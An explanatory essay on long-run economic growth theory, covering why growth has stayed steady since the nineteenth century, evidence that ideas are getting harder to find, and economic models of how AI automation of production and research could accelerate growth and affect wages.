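Growiec's division of history is mainly a way of describing it. An earlier statement of the theory, *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, has four eras, while *Industry 4.0?* has five revolutions. Other writers count computers and AI as the third and fourth industrial revolutions, and start the third in 1960. Growiec has a good reason for separating computers and AI from the industrial revolution, because machines that process information can relieve a shortage that engines can't. But he doesn't test whether his dates fit the growth record better than other dates. Growiec and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework doesn't explain what causes the revolutions.

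The claim that growth accelerates from era to era is hard to test because the measure changes. Growiec (2022), in *Accelerating Growth in the Past*, finds that growth sped up "by orders of magnitude" after each revolution, using measures that range from population to GDP to useful data. A new technology usually grows quickly from a small base, so choosing a new measure for each era makes a finding of acceleration likely. Growiec told Obserwator Finansowy that GDP largely measures physical action and may miss some digital growth, much as crop yields would have missed the growth of industry. He may be right, but then slow GDP growth can't count as evidence against the theory.

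Energy is also missing from the equation, because Growiec and colleagues assume that energy, raw materials and data are so cheap and plentiful that they never limit production. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) does include energy as an input, for countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States. Energy contributes to growth in almost all of them, but less than labour and the technology that makes labour more productive. Such calculations weight each input by its share of income, so they can understate the contribution of an input that is cheap but essential. They show that energy has mattered in modern growth, but can't show whether access to it caused the Industrial Revolution.

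The framework provides no dates either. In the interview, given during the COVID-19 pandemic, Growiec thought that AI would probably not surpass people in general ability within 20 to 40 years. By November 2023, he had written that it might do so quite soon, citing a forecast of 2032. His May 2025 slides list other people's forecasts, ranging from before 2030 to about 2050. His expectations changed because AI improved, while his theory of production stayed much the same.

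The most testable prediction of the 2023 and 2024 versions is that growth can't accelerate for long while people still do essential thinking tasks, however good AI becomes at everything else. If GWP grew by 10% a year for decades under those conditions, these versions would be wrong. Steady growth under the same conditions would be consistent with them.

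## Why has growth been steady since the nineteenth century?

If Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas had continued, growth would have kept accelerating. Instead, American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Part of the reason is that families stopped having more children as they got richer, a pattern Kremer took from the data but didn't explain. But smaller families don't explain why growth settled near a constant rate instead of gradually stopping.

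### Fewer children, more schooling

In Western Europe, higher output at first went mostly into supporting more people. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) reports that population growth made up two-thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the 1900s. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born at the start of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born around its end.

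Galor and Weil link these two changes. Where farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date, and schooling helps people judge and use the new methods. Faster technical change therefore makes schooling more valuable, so parents give each child more of it. This takes up parents' time, so they have fewer children.

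In the model, parents with enough income spend a fixed share of their time on children:

children per parent = time for all children / (basic care per child + schooling per child)

Suppose parents give 30% of their time to children, and basic care takes 15% for each child. Without schooling, each parent has two children. Each child has only one parent in the model, so the population doubles every generation. If schooling takes another 15% per child, each parent has one child and the population stays constant. Higher income alone doesn't change family size in this theory, whereas the usual explanation is that parents choose smaller families because they are rich.

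When parents live close to subsistence, extra income leads them to have more children, so technical progress at first makes populations grow faster. A larger population also improves technology faster, until the pace of change makes schooling worthwhile. Educated people then speed up technology further, which makes schooling more valuable still, and this feedback eventually slows population growth.

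The model is hard to test because technical change pushes births in both directions. English schooling had already more than doubled before fertility peaked in 1871. This fits the model, since rising incomes can outweigh the cost of schooling for a while, but a much earlier or later peak would fit too. The model explains the fall in births better than it explains steady growth. In the model, a larger population still makes technology grow faster, so growth would keep speeding up, by smaller and smaller amounts, as long as the population grew.

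*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains how production stopped depending on land. In its model, people can make the same good on farms, which need land, or in factories, which don't. Productivity rises at a fixed rate in each. At first only farms are worth running, and population growth absorbs every gain. Once factories become productive enough to be profitable, almost all workers and capital move to them within three generations, and a larger population no longer means less land for each worker to use. The value of American farmland did fall from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. But growth is steady in this model only because factory productivity rises at a fixed rate, and Hansen and Prescott acknowledge that they can't explain why population growth eventually fell.

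### Why constant growth needs more and more researchers

Charles Jones has developed a different explanation since 1995, which starts from the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

More researchers raise the growth rate. If β is positive, a larger stock of knowledge lowers it, because new ideas have become harder to find. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, then L^λ grows at λn and A^β at βg. Setting the two equal gives

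g = λn/β

For example, if λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Ideas drive growth, but growth lasts only while the number of researchers keeps rising, which in the long run requires a growing population.

Growth in this model returns to its steady rate after a disturbance. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up. Roodman found that growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume it, and this model assumes it for population. Jones defends that assumption by pointing out that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. He sees no similar reason for knowledge or skill to grow exponentially.

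Paul Romer's 1990 model sets β to 0. The growth rate is then δ·L^λ, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, and a rising number makes growth accelerate. Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen enormously while growth had not sped up.

With a positive β and a fixed number of researchers, growth slows but never stops. If β is 3 and technology initially grows 1% a year, the rate halves in about 33 years and falls to 0.25% after a century. Moving more people into research raises growth only temporarily. Jones calculates that if β is 3, an economy growing at 2%, with a long-run rate of 1%, would slow to 1.5% after 14 years.

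Growth may not return to a steady rate if knowledge can also become obsolete. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a burst of discovery can make new ideas so hard to find that researchers no longer replace the knowledge being lost. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the cycle starts again. This happens only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises very steeply as knowledge grows, and Le Van and colleagues chose the model's parameter values to test the theory, not to match a real economy.

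### Measuring how much harder ideas get

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested Romer's assumption that a constant number of researchers can produce constant growth. It defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If Romer's assumption were right, this ratio would stay the same over time.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. This method also allows for a decline in researchers' average ability, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending.

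| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975 to 2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968 to 2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| 149 listed companies (sales) | 1980s to 2010s | 14-fold | 40-fold |

For breast cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials and results by years of life saved. Counting all medical publications instead gives smaller declines in research productivity, about eightfold for breast cancer and fivefold for heart disease.

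The chip industry is the clearest case because the number of transistors on a chip doubled so regularly, every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. In the version of their paper published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 version gives a range of 8 to 26 times for the whole industry, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

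Figures for the whole economy could be misleading on their own. If the number of products grew as fast as the number of researchers, each product could have a research team of constant size and improve at a constant rate. So Bloom and colleagues also studied individual technologies and companies. They found falling research productivity in almost all of them, although in cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

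The main risk is that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" undercounts research from earlier decades, which would make the rise in research effort look too large. The paper includes chip companies that have since disappeared to try to avoid this. An undercount would also have to be very large to explain an 18-fold or 23-fold rise.

Jones concludes that β is about 3 for the economy as a whole if λ is 1, somewhat below Roodman's figure of 4. Estimates for single technologies range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips have a low β despite the 18-fold rise in effort because that effort produced an enormous improvement.

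Suppose β is 3 and technology grows 1% a year, so that it doubles in 70 years. A^3 then rises eightfold, and the number of researchers must also rise eightfold to keep growth at 1%. After another 70 years, there must be 64 times as many researchers as at the start. Assuming a smaller λ doesn't change these numbers, because the same data would then imply a proportionally smaller β. At its current growth of about 0.8% a year, world population would rise by only 75% in the first 70 years, so the share of people who do research would have to rise more than fourfold.

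### Where American growth came from

A rising share of people in research has helped to keep growth going so far, along with several other changes that can't continue forever. Jones breaks down the roughly 2% yearly growth in American income per person since 1950 as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it can't continue forever |
|---|---|---|
| More people in research, as a share of the population | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
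| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | Gains end once everyone has a suitable job |
| More people in work, as a share of the population | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as population keeps growing |

The education figure comes from average schooling, which rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century. Each extra year raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. This source of growth is fading because the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s. The gain from better use of talent came as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined and they gained access to jobs that had been closed to them.

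The split between population growth and the rising research share is less certain. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas, but he can't directly observe how much came from each source. He assumes that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grows 1% a year, so he attributes a third of a point to population growth and the rest to the rising research share.

If this breakdown is right, growth held steady at 2% partly by coincidence, because several temporary changes added up to a fairly constant total. Once those changes end, only the 0.3 points from population growth would remain. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, expect growth to slow for this reason, although they think China, India and other emerging economies could keep the world's supply of researchers growing quickly for a few more decades. Jones adds that many talented people,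 including women and people in poorer countries, have never had the chance to become inventors.

A shrinking population would eventually bring technical progress to a halt. Suppose β is 3, technology is growing 1% a year, and the number of researchers starts falling by 0.5% a year. The same equation implies that technology can never rise by more than about 91% in total. Steady 1% growth would produce the same increase in 65 years.

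### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It argues that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. With American TFP set at 1 in 1947, the paper finds that it has since gained about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at the start, but only 1.25% once TFP had reached 2, and 1% when it reached 2.5. On this view, productivity growth has slowed in percentage terms, which has puzzled economists, because the same yearly gain is being added to a larger total.

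Callum Jones and colleagues tested how well constant yearly gains and exponential growth would each have forecast American TFP ten years ahead, using data from 1890 to 2022. They started with a 90% probability that growth is exponential and let the growth rate drift over time. The two patterns could not be distinguished before about 1960, but by 2022 the probability of constant yearly gains was close to 100%. The typical forecast error was 0.26 with constant gains and 0.40 with exponential growth, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

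Forecasts that assumed constant gains were also more accurate for all but one of 23 countries since 1950. Productivity rose in nearly a straight line even in South Korea and Taiwan, whose economies grew exceptionally fast. The evidence for China was unclear. Professional forecasters' predictions since 1992 also fit constant gains better, but this is weaker evidence because the forecasters may have expected recent slow growth to continue.

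The size of the yearly gain has changed over time. In the American data it roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950, and in a 2022 paper Thomas Philippon found earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. This history looks somewhat like Hanson's growth modes, but with straight lines instead of exponential curves. Neither forecasting model could predict the break in the 1930s. Horii (2025) points out in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that Philippon's theory allows sustained long-run growth only if new breaks keep making the line steeper. Without a new break, TFP growth in the United States would be about 0.8% in 2026 and 0.6% by 2066.

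Assuming that technology improves by a constant amount each year doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. If a fixed number of researchers produced a fixed gain each year, β would be 1, and Callum Jones and colleagues suggest it is close to that. But research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s. If yearly gains stayed the same, each researcher added far less to technology even in absolute terms, which points to a β well above 1. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that the puzzle remains, and they note that official research spending covers only part of the work that goes into innovation.

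Horii accepts that GDP per person has grown steadily but argues that this doesn't require any individual product to improve exponentially. Statisticians compare the quantities of goods in consecutive years at the same prices, then multiply the yearly growth rates together. If new products keep arriving, get cheaper as they age and eventually take up little of people's spending, measured GDP can grow at a constant percentage rate forever, even if the population and the number of new products each year stay constant. Horii regards this growth as real, since no amount of money could have bought modern medicine 200 years ago. His theory shows that GDP can grow steadily without an increase in the number of researchers, but it doesn't show that the growth of the past 150 years arose this way.

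### Is steady growth normal or a pause?

In Jones's theory, steady growth is the normal state of an economy with a steadily growing population. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from acceleration, or a step towards slower growth.

Roodman's main objection to Jones is that American incomes kept growing steadily while population growth slowed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world, and education and the share of people in research rose over the same period. But Jones's breakdown supports part of Roodman's view. If more than four-fifths of recent growth came from temporary sources, the American economy has not been in its long-run state either. However, the breakdown suggests that growth will slow rather than accelerate again.

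Anyone who sees steady growth as a pause also has to show that the old loop was strong enough to keep growth accelerating. In Kremer's model, the scale effect is B = λ − β(1−α), where 1−α is the weight of land in production. If λ is 1, β is 3 and land's weight is a third, B is 0 and the loop produces only exponential growth. If land's weight is instead 0.1, Roodman's figure for natural resources, B is 0.7 and growth accelerates. Ideas may also have been easier to find in the past, but Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole economy start in the 1930s, so they can't show how quickly ideas got harder to find while the loop was running.

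The link from output to researchers has clearly weakened, because higher output no longer leads to more people. If output per person doubles, a research budget that is a fixed share of output doubles too. But researchers' wages also roughly double, so the larger budget pays for about the same number of researchers. The old feedback would return if higher incomes led to larger families again, or if research budgets could buy machines that do researchers' work.

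## What do the models predict once machines can replace workers?

If machines could do people's work, building more machines would again turn output into workers. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this would restart the old loop between people and ideas, with AI systems in place of extra people.

In most growth models, growth would rise once machines can replace workers, but how it rises depends on the model. Growth could settle at a higher constant rate, keep speeding up while output stays finite, or speed up so much that output approaches infinity in a finite time (a singularity).

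### From 4% growth to 45%

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson gets a higher constant rate. He divides the inputs to production into labour, computers and all other capital. Ordinary computers help people do their jobs. Machine intelligence can do the jobs itself, so Hanson counts it as labour, but people can buy more of it at the price of computers. In steady growth,

growth of output = (g + a·n + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

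Here g is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights in production are a for human labour, k for other capital and c for computers, including machine intelligence. The denominator reflects a multiplier effect. Extra output pays for more capital and computers, which produce more output, and so on.

Hanson sets a at 0.25, k at 0.5 and c at 0.02. Population grows 1.5% a year, technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before machines can replace workers, growth is

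(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

When machines take over all the jobs, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Once machines can replace workers, the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people kept some jobs, perhaps because customers want a human to serve them, growth would be slower but still very fast.

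| Who does the work | Weight of human labour | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Mostly machines | 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 0 | 45% | 18 months |

Most of this jump comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the same equation would give growth of 2.9% with human workers and 4.3% with machines. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth with machines would be 25%. Hanson's tenfold acceleration therefore requires machine workers to keep getting cheaper as quickly as computer chips once did, even after machines run the whole economy.

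Growth stays constant in this model because Hanson assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate and that the three inputs together have diminishing returns. He also tried a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves as people gain experience of production, and chose its parameters to match the same initial growth rate of 4.3%. In this version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. Moving 1% of production to machines has such a large effect because the chosen parameters already put the economy very close to the threshold for accelerating growth. Past automation has moved far more work than that without any such jump, so the exact threshold is hard to believe.

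### Automating every task, or almost every task

People have been automating work for two centuries while growth in rich countries stayed fairly steady. A good model of AI has to fit that record too. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira that doesn't:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

In this model, income per person grows at g/(1−a), where g is the growth rate of technology and a is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves 1% a year, income growth is 1.5% a year with a third of tasks automated, 2% with half and 10% with 90%. Growth should therefore have risen as automation spread.

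Aghion and colleagues assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. In one simulation, growth settles at 2% a year and workers continue to earn about two-thirds of all income, much as in the twentieth century, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Workers keep their share because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human work.

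Complete automation is different. If machines can do every task in production, output is Y = A·K, as in Growiec's account of full automation. Steady technical progress adds g to his growth formula:

growth = g + s·A − δ

Here s and δ are again the invested share of output and the rate at which machines wear out. Growth keeps rising because A does, but output is finite at every date. The acceleration can be slow. The fully automated economy in the earlier example grew about 3% a year when a dollar of machines produced 33 cents of output. If its technology also improves 1% a year, its annual growth rate starts at 4.3% and reaches 13% after 70 years and 29% after 140.

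Automating research can produce a singularity. If machines do all the research while people still produce the goods, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = K·A^(1−β)

In these models, better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, is below 1. But Charles Jones puts β at about 3 for the whole economy, and at that value ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of machines grows.

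A singularity is also possible when machines do only some of the tasks in each activity, as long as σ is exactly 1. Let a be the automated share of production and b the automated share of research. Capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(b/(1−a) − β)

The growth rate rises with A if b/(1−a) is greater than β. If β is 3 and two-thirds of production is automated, even fully automating research is not enough. With 80% of production automated, machines must do more than 60% of research, and with 90%, more than 30%. Automating more production makes the condition much easier to meet because each improvement in technology then leads to more capital.

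Aghion and colleagues also describe an AI system that makes itself infinitely intelligent. Output becomes infinite only if the system can also improve physical work without limit.

### Why automating production is the surer route

In a 2026 review, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not.

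Suppose that machines do all the research but production still needs people. When technology doubles, output doubles, and so does the number of research machines people can afford. But if β is 3, keeping technology growing at the same rate then takes eight times as much research effort. The extra machines are too few to sustain growth by themselves, so long-run growth again depends on population growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research raises the long-run growth rate from a third of population growth to a half. If population grows 0.8% a year, that is an increase from about 0.27% to 0.4%.

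Machines that can do all the work in production can build more machines, so their number can grow exponentially without new ideas. This result therefore doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of β. If technology also improves, each machine builds copies faster. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

| What machines can do | Technology and resources | Growth of output |
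|---|---|---|
| All production | Fixed technology, no scarce resources | Higher constant rate |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, resources keep a fixed weight | Higher constant rate |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, no scarce resources | Rate keeps rising, output stays finite |
| All research | β above 1 | Higher constant rate while population grows |
| All research | β below 1 | Singularity |
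| Both | β at 3, resources have a weight of 5% | Singularity |

The last row combines the two loops. Capital multiplies so readily that it outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

When only production is automated and natural resources keep a fixed weight, Trammell and Korinek's formula for output growth is the same as Zeira's, g/(1−a), where g is the growth rate of technology and a is now the share of income earned by all inputs that output can buy. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so full automation would raise a from about a third to 0.95. Technology growth of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

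But the economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. With the same investment, wear and starting output per dollar of machines as in the example above, growth begins at about 4% and reaches 10% only after some 80 years. The predicted direction of change is robust, but the speed depends on how much a machine costs compared with what it produces.

Automating research could still matter a great deal for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might produce the machines that automate production, but it might also achieve less than hoped if experiments have to be done in sequence,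 or if new inventions replace old ones so quickly that nobody profits from inventing.

### How quickly could machines multiply?

Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages would eventually make it profitable to replace workers with machines, even if the machines never got cheaper. If capital has a weight of one third, this happens once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a machine that can do a worker's job. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. On those figures, a machine worker would be a better investment than ordinary equipment at any price below about $850,000.

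Very fast growth requires a much lower price. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technical progress at all, where people invest part of output in AI workers and the rest in other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With an investment share s of 20%, the limit is $15,000. To estimate the actual cost, they assume that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that AI software uses computing power just as efficiently. At the chip prices of the time, that much computing power also cost about $15,000. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. Replacing workers first becomes profitable at $850,000, where growth is about 2%. Machines could therefore take over most jobs while growth stayed far below 30%.

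The estimate of $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each. Adding one to every AI worker would cut growth in their model to about 7%, though many jobs need no body and mass production would make robots cheaper. Falling chip prices would raise growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a figure that these prices halve about every two and a half years, so if AI workers arrived a decade later, the computing part of each one would be about 16 times cheaper.

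*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats it as possible that the number of robots could double in a matter of months, at least at first. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, and they might earn that back quickly if they can work around the clock. If a robot paid for itself in six months and its owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double in about four months. The paper notes that outside investment could shorten this further. But these figures describe a new industry in which robots are scarce. As robots become common, each earns less, and the economy also has to build the factories, power stations and vehicles they work with.

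The loop also needs people to keep investing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates this condition from machines' technical ability to reproduce themselves. Machines may have that ability while the income they generate leads to too little saving to pay for maintenance and further automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks, the economy reaches full automation and a singularity as long as the share of output saved never falls below some positive level. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving is unlikely to stop the acceleration, because higher returns on machines make saving more rewarding. With standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop it.

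### The case for growth above 30% a year

Davidson asks whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year this century, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. Passing that threshold is different from accelerating, because the economy in Hanson's model passes it at a constant growth rate, and an economy can accelerate for more than a century without reaching it.

Both accounts rely mainly on the restored loop. Davidson adds that steady growth is only about 120 years old, and that someone who admits they don't understand why growth sped up in the past shouldn't rule out its speeding up again. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automation could cause a large one-off gain even if it were never complete. If σ is 0.5 and machines supply unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks, moving people and equipment to the remaining tenth raises output 100-fold. If that rise takes less than about 17 years, growth averages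 more than 30% a year. But the calculation assumes unlimited machine work, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

Falling research productivity need not prevent growth from accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines do all the research, growth accelerates as long as the inputs that can be bought with output have a combined weight above 0.68 in production. Capital alone is well below that today, but capital and machine labour together would easily exceed it because natural resources have such a small weight.

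A more basic objection is that no large economy has ever grown at close to 30% a year. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, finds this unconvincing. In his review of Davidson's report, he argues that the tenfold increase depends on which early growth rate one picks, and that if early growth was close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. He says history shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but not that it can rise by 30.

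He also points out that at 30% growth a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which he rounds up to 1,000. American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving, so he calls this ten times all the progress in history. That overstates the gap. Growth in these models is measured in doublings, and a 700-fold rise takes less than one and a half times as many doublings as a 100-fold rise, though achieving it in 25 years would still be extraordinary.

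His objection about what machines can supply is harder to answer. If AI drives every car, adding more cars doesn't get anyone to work faster, and it may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle and new infrastructure. These take time to build and would ruin the owners of the old kind, who would have good reason to lobby against them. The growth models can leave out this problem because doubling the number of people and machines doubles output without making anyone richer. But if the extra workers are AI systems that consume nothing, the same humans have to find a use for all the extra output.

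Davidson replies that output could grow a great deal even with present technology. Average output per person in the world is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would require a 100-fold increase, which would take about 18 years at close to 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument but accept that growth above 30% would be much harder if AI couldn't also speed up research. The reply is more convincing for services that AI could provide in large amounts, such as medical advice or teaching, than for other things the rich buy, such as large houses in sought-after places or other people's time.

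Governments might also prevent such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely, because the rewards for any country that allowed it would be so large. Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country, but smugglers got both out, along with blueprints, until Parliament repealed the bans. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home.

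Slow automation, like regulation, could limit growth. If automation raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would take that long. They also expect automating the last tasks to bring the largest gains, because that would remove the last obstacles. In that case, a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth at first and a surge near the end.

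Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. If the objections were independent and each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be only a 39% chance that all nine were wrong. But they argue that the objections aren't independent. Several hold only if σ is very low, and AI capable enough to overcome one obstacle would probably overcome others. They conclude that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

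Davidson puts the chance of growth above 30% at more than a third if machines can do every job more cheaply than people, and at more than 10% allowing for the possibility that such machines don't arrive this century. Because the economic data showed no acceleration, he also thought growth that fast was unlikely before about 2040. Benjamin Jones gives no number but calls such growth very unlikely.

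### What would happen to wages?

In Hanson's model, wages rise with output per person until machines can do people's jobs at the same cost. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. People who own a share of the machines could still get much richer.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation raises wages at first, because workers are scarce relative to the machines that support them. If there are enough machines to do the work of nine people for every human worker, wages can stay high until machines can do 90% of tasks. After that, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. If capital roughly doubles, so that machines can do the work of 19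 people for every human worker, the turning point moves to 95%.

Korinek and Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four cases. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times faster, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the fourth case, AI automates many jobs quickly and the remaining, more difficult ones slowly. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

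Trammell and Korinek are less certain that full automation would lower wages. If machines were perfect substitutes for people and nothing else were scarce, wages would stagnate, much as immigration by people with the same skills leaves wages unchanged once investment catches up. If people remained even slightly different from machines, their wages could rise rapidly along with output. Wages are more likely to fall if land or other resources are scarce, because people and machines then compete for them. Korinek and Suh find that wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, even though machines could do them.

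## Would automating AI research be enough by itself?

If machines did all the world's research but people still produced the goods, growth probably wouldn't explode, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the supply of research machines. AI research may be an exception. When researchers make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more AI workers, which can do more AI research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a similar feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". This software loop doesn't need a larger economy to pay for it, so it could run inside a few companies while GDP grew at its usual pace.

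### More researchers from the same chips

Ord sets out the simplest version of the loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power devoted to AI research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

L = C·A

Putting this into the idea production function, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), and dividing by A gives

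growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the hyperbolic equation again, with the scale effect B equal to λ − β. When λ is greater than β, each gain in efficiency adds research labour faster than it makes the next gain harder, so efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. When the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. When λ is smaller, its growth rate falls.

The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same, so Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a lower bound because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. He thinks nobody has yet modelled that properly.

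We can roughly estimate the ratio λ/β from past data. In steady growth, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so the ratio is above 1 if software efficiency has grown faster than the effort behind it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its figures from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, for a ratio of about 1.39. But Chan and colleagues also cite an estimate with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09.

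The outcomes differ greatly across that range. Chan and colleagues assume that efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first. The table shows what would happen next at different ratios if β stays at 1.01.

| λ/β | First doubling | Second doubling | Nine doublings (512-fold) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 4.5 months | 5.4 months | 8 years | never |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | never |
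| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 17 months | after 19 months |
| 2.09 | 4.5 months | 2.1 months | 8 months | after 8 months |

Li and colleagues calculate that a plausible distribution with this 90% range gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. They point out that the estimate is only as reliable as the range.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. But past growth is mainly evidence about the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 would imply a β of about 0.72, and the loop would still be explosive. A bigger difficulty is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their record how much progress would come from adding researchers alone.

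### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

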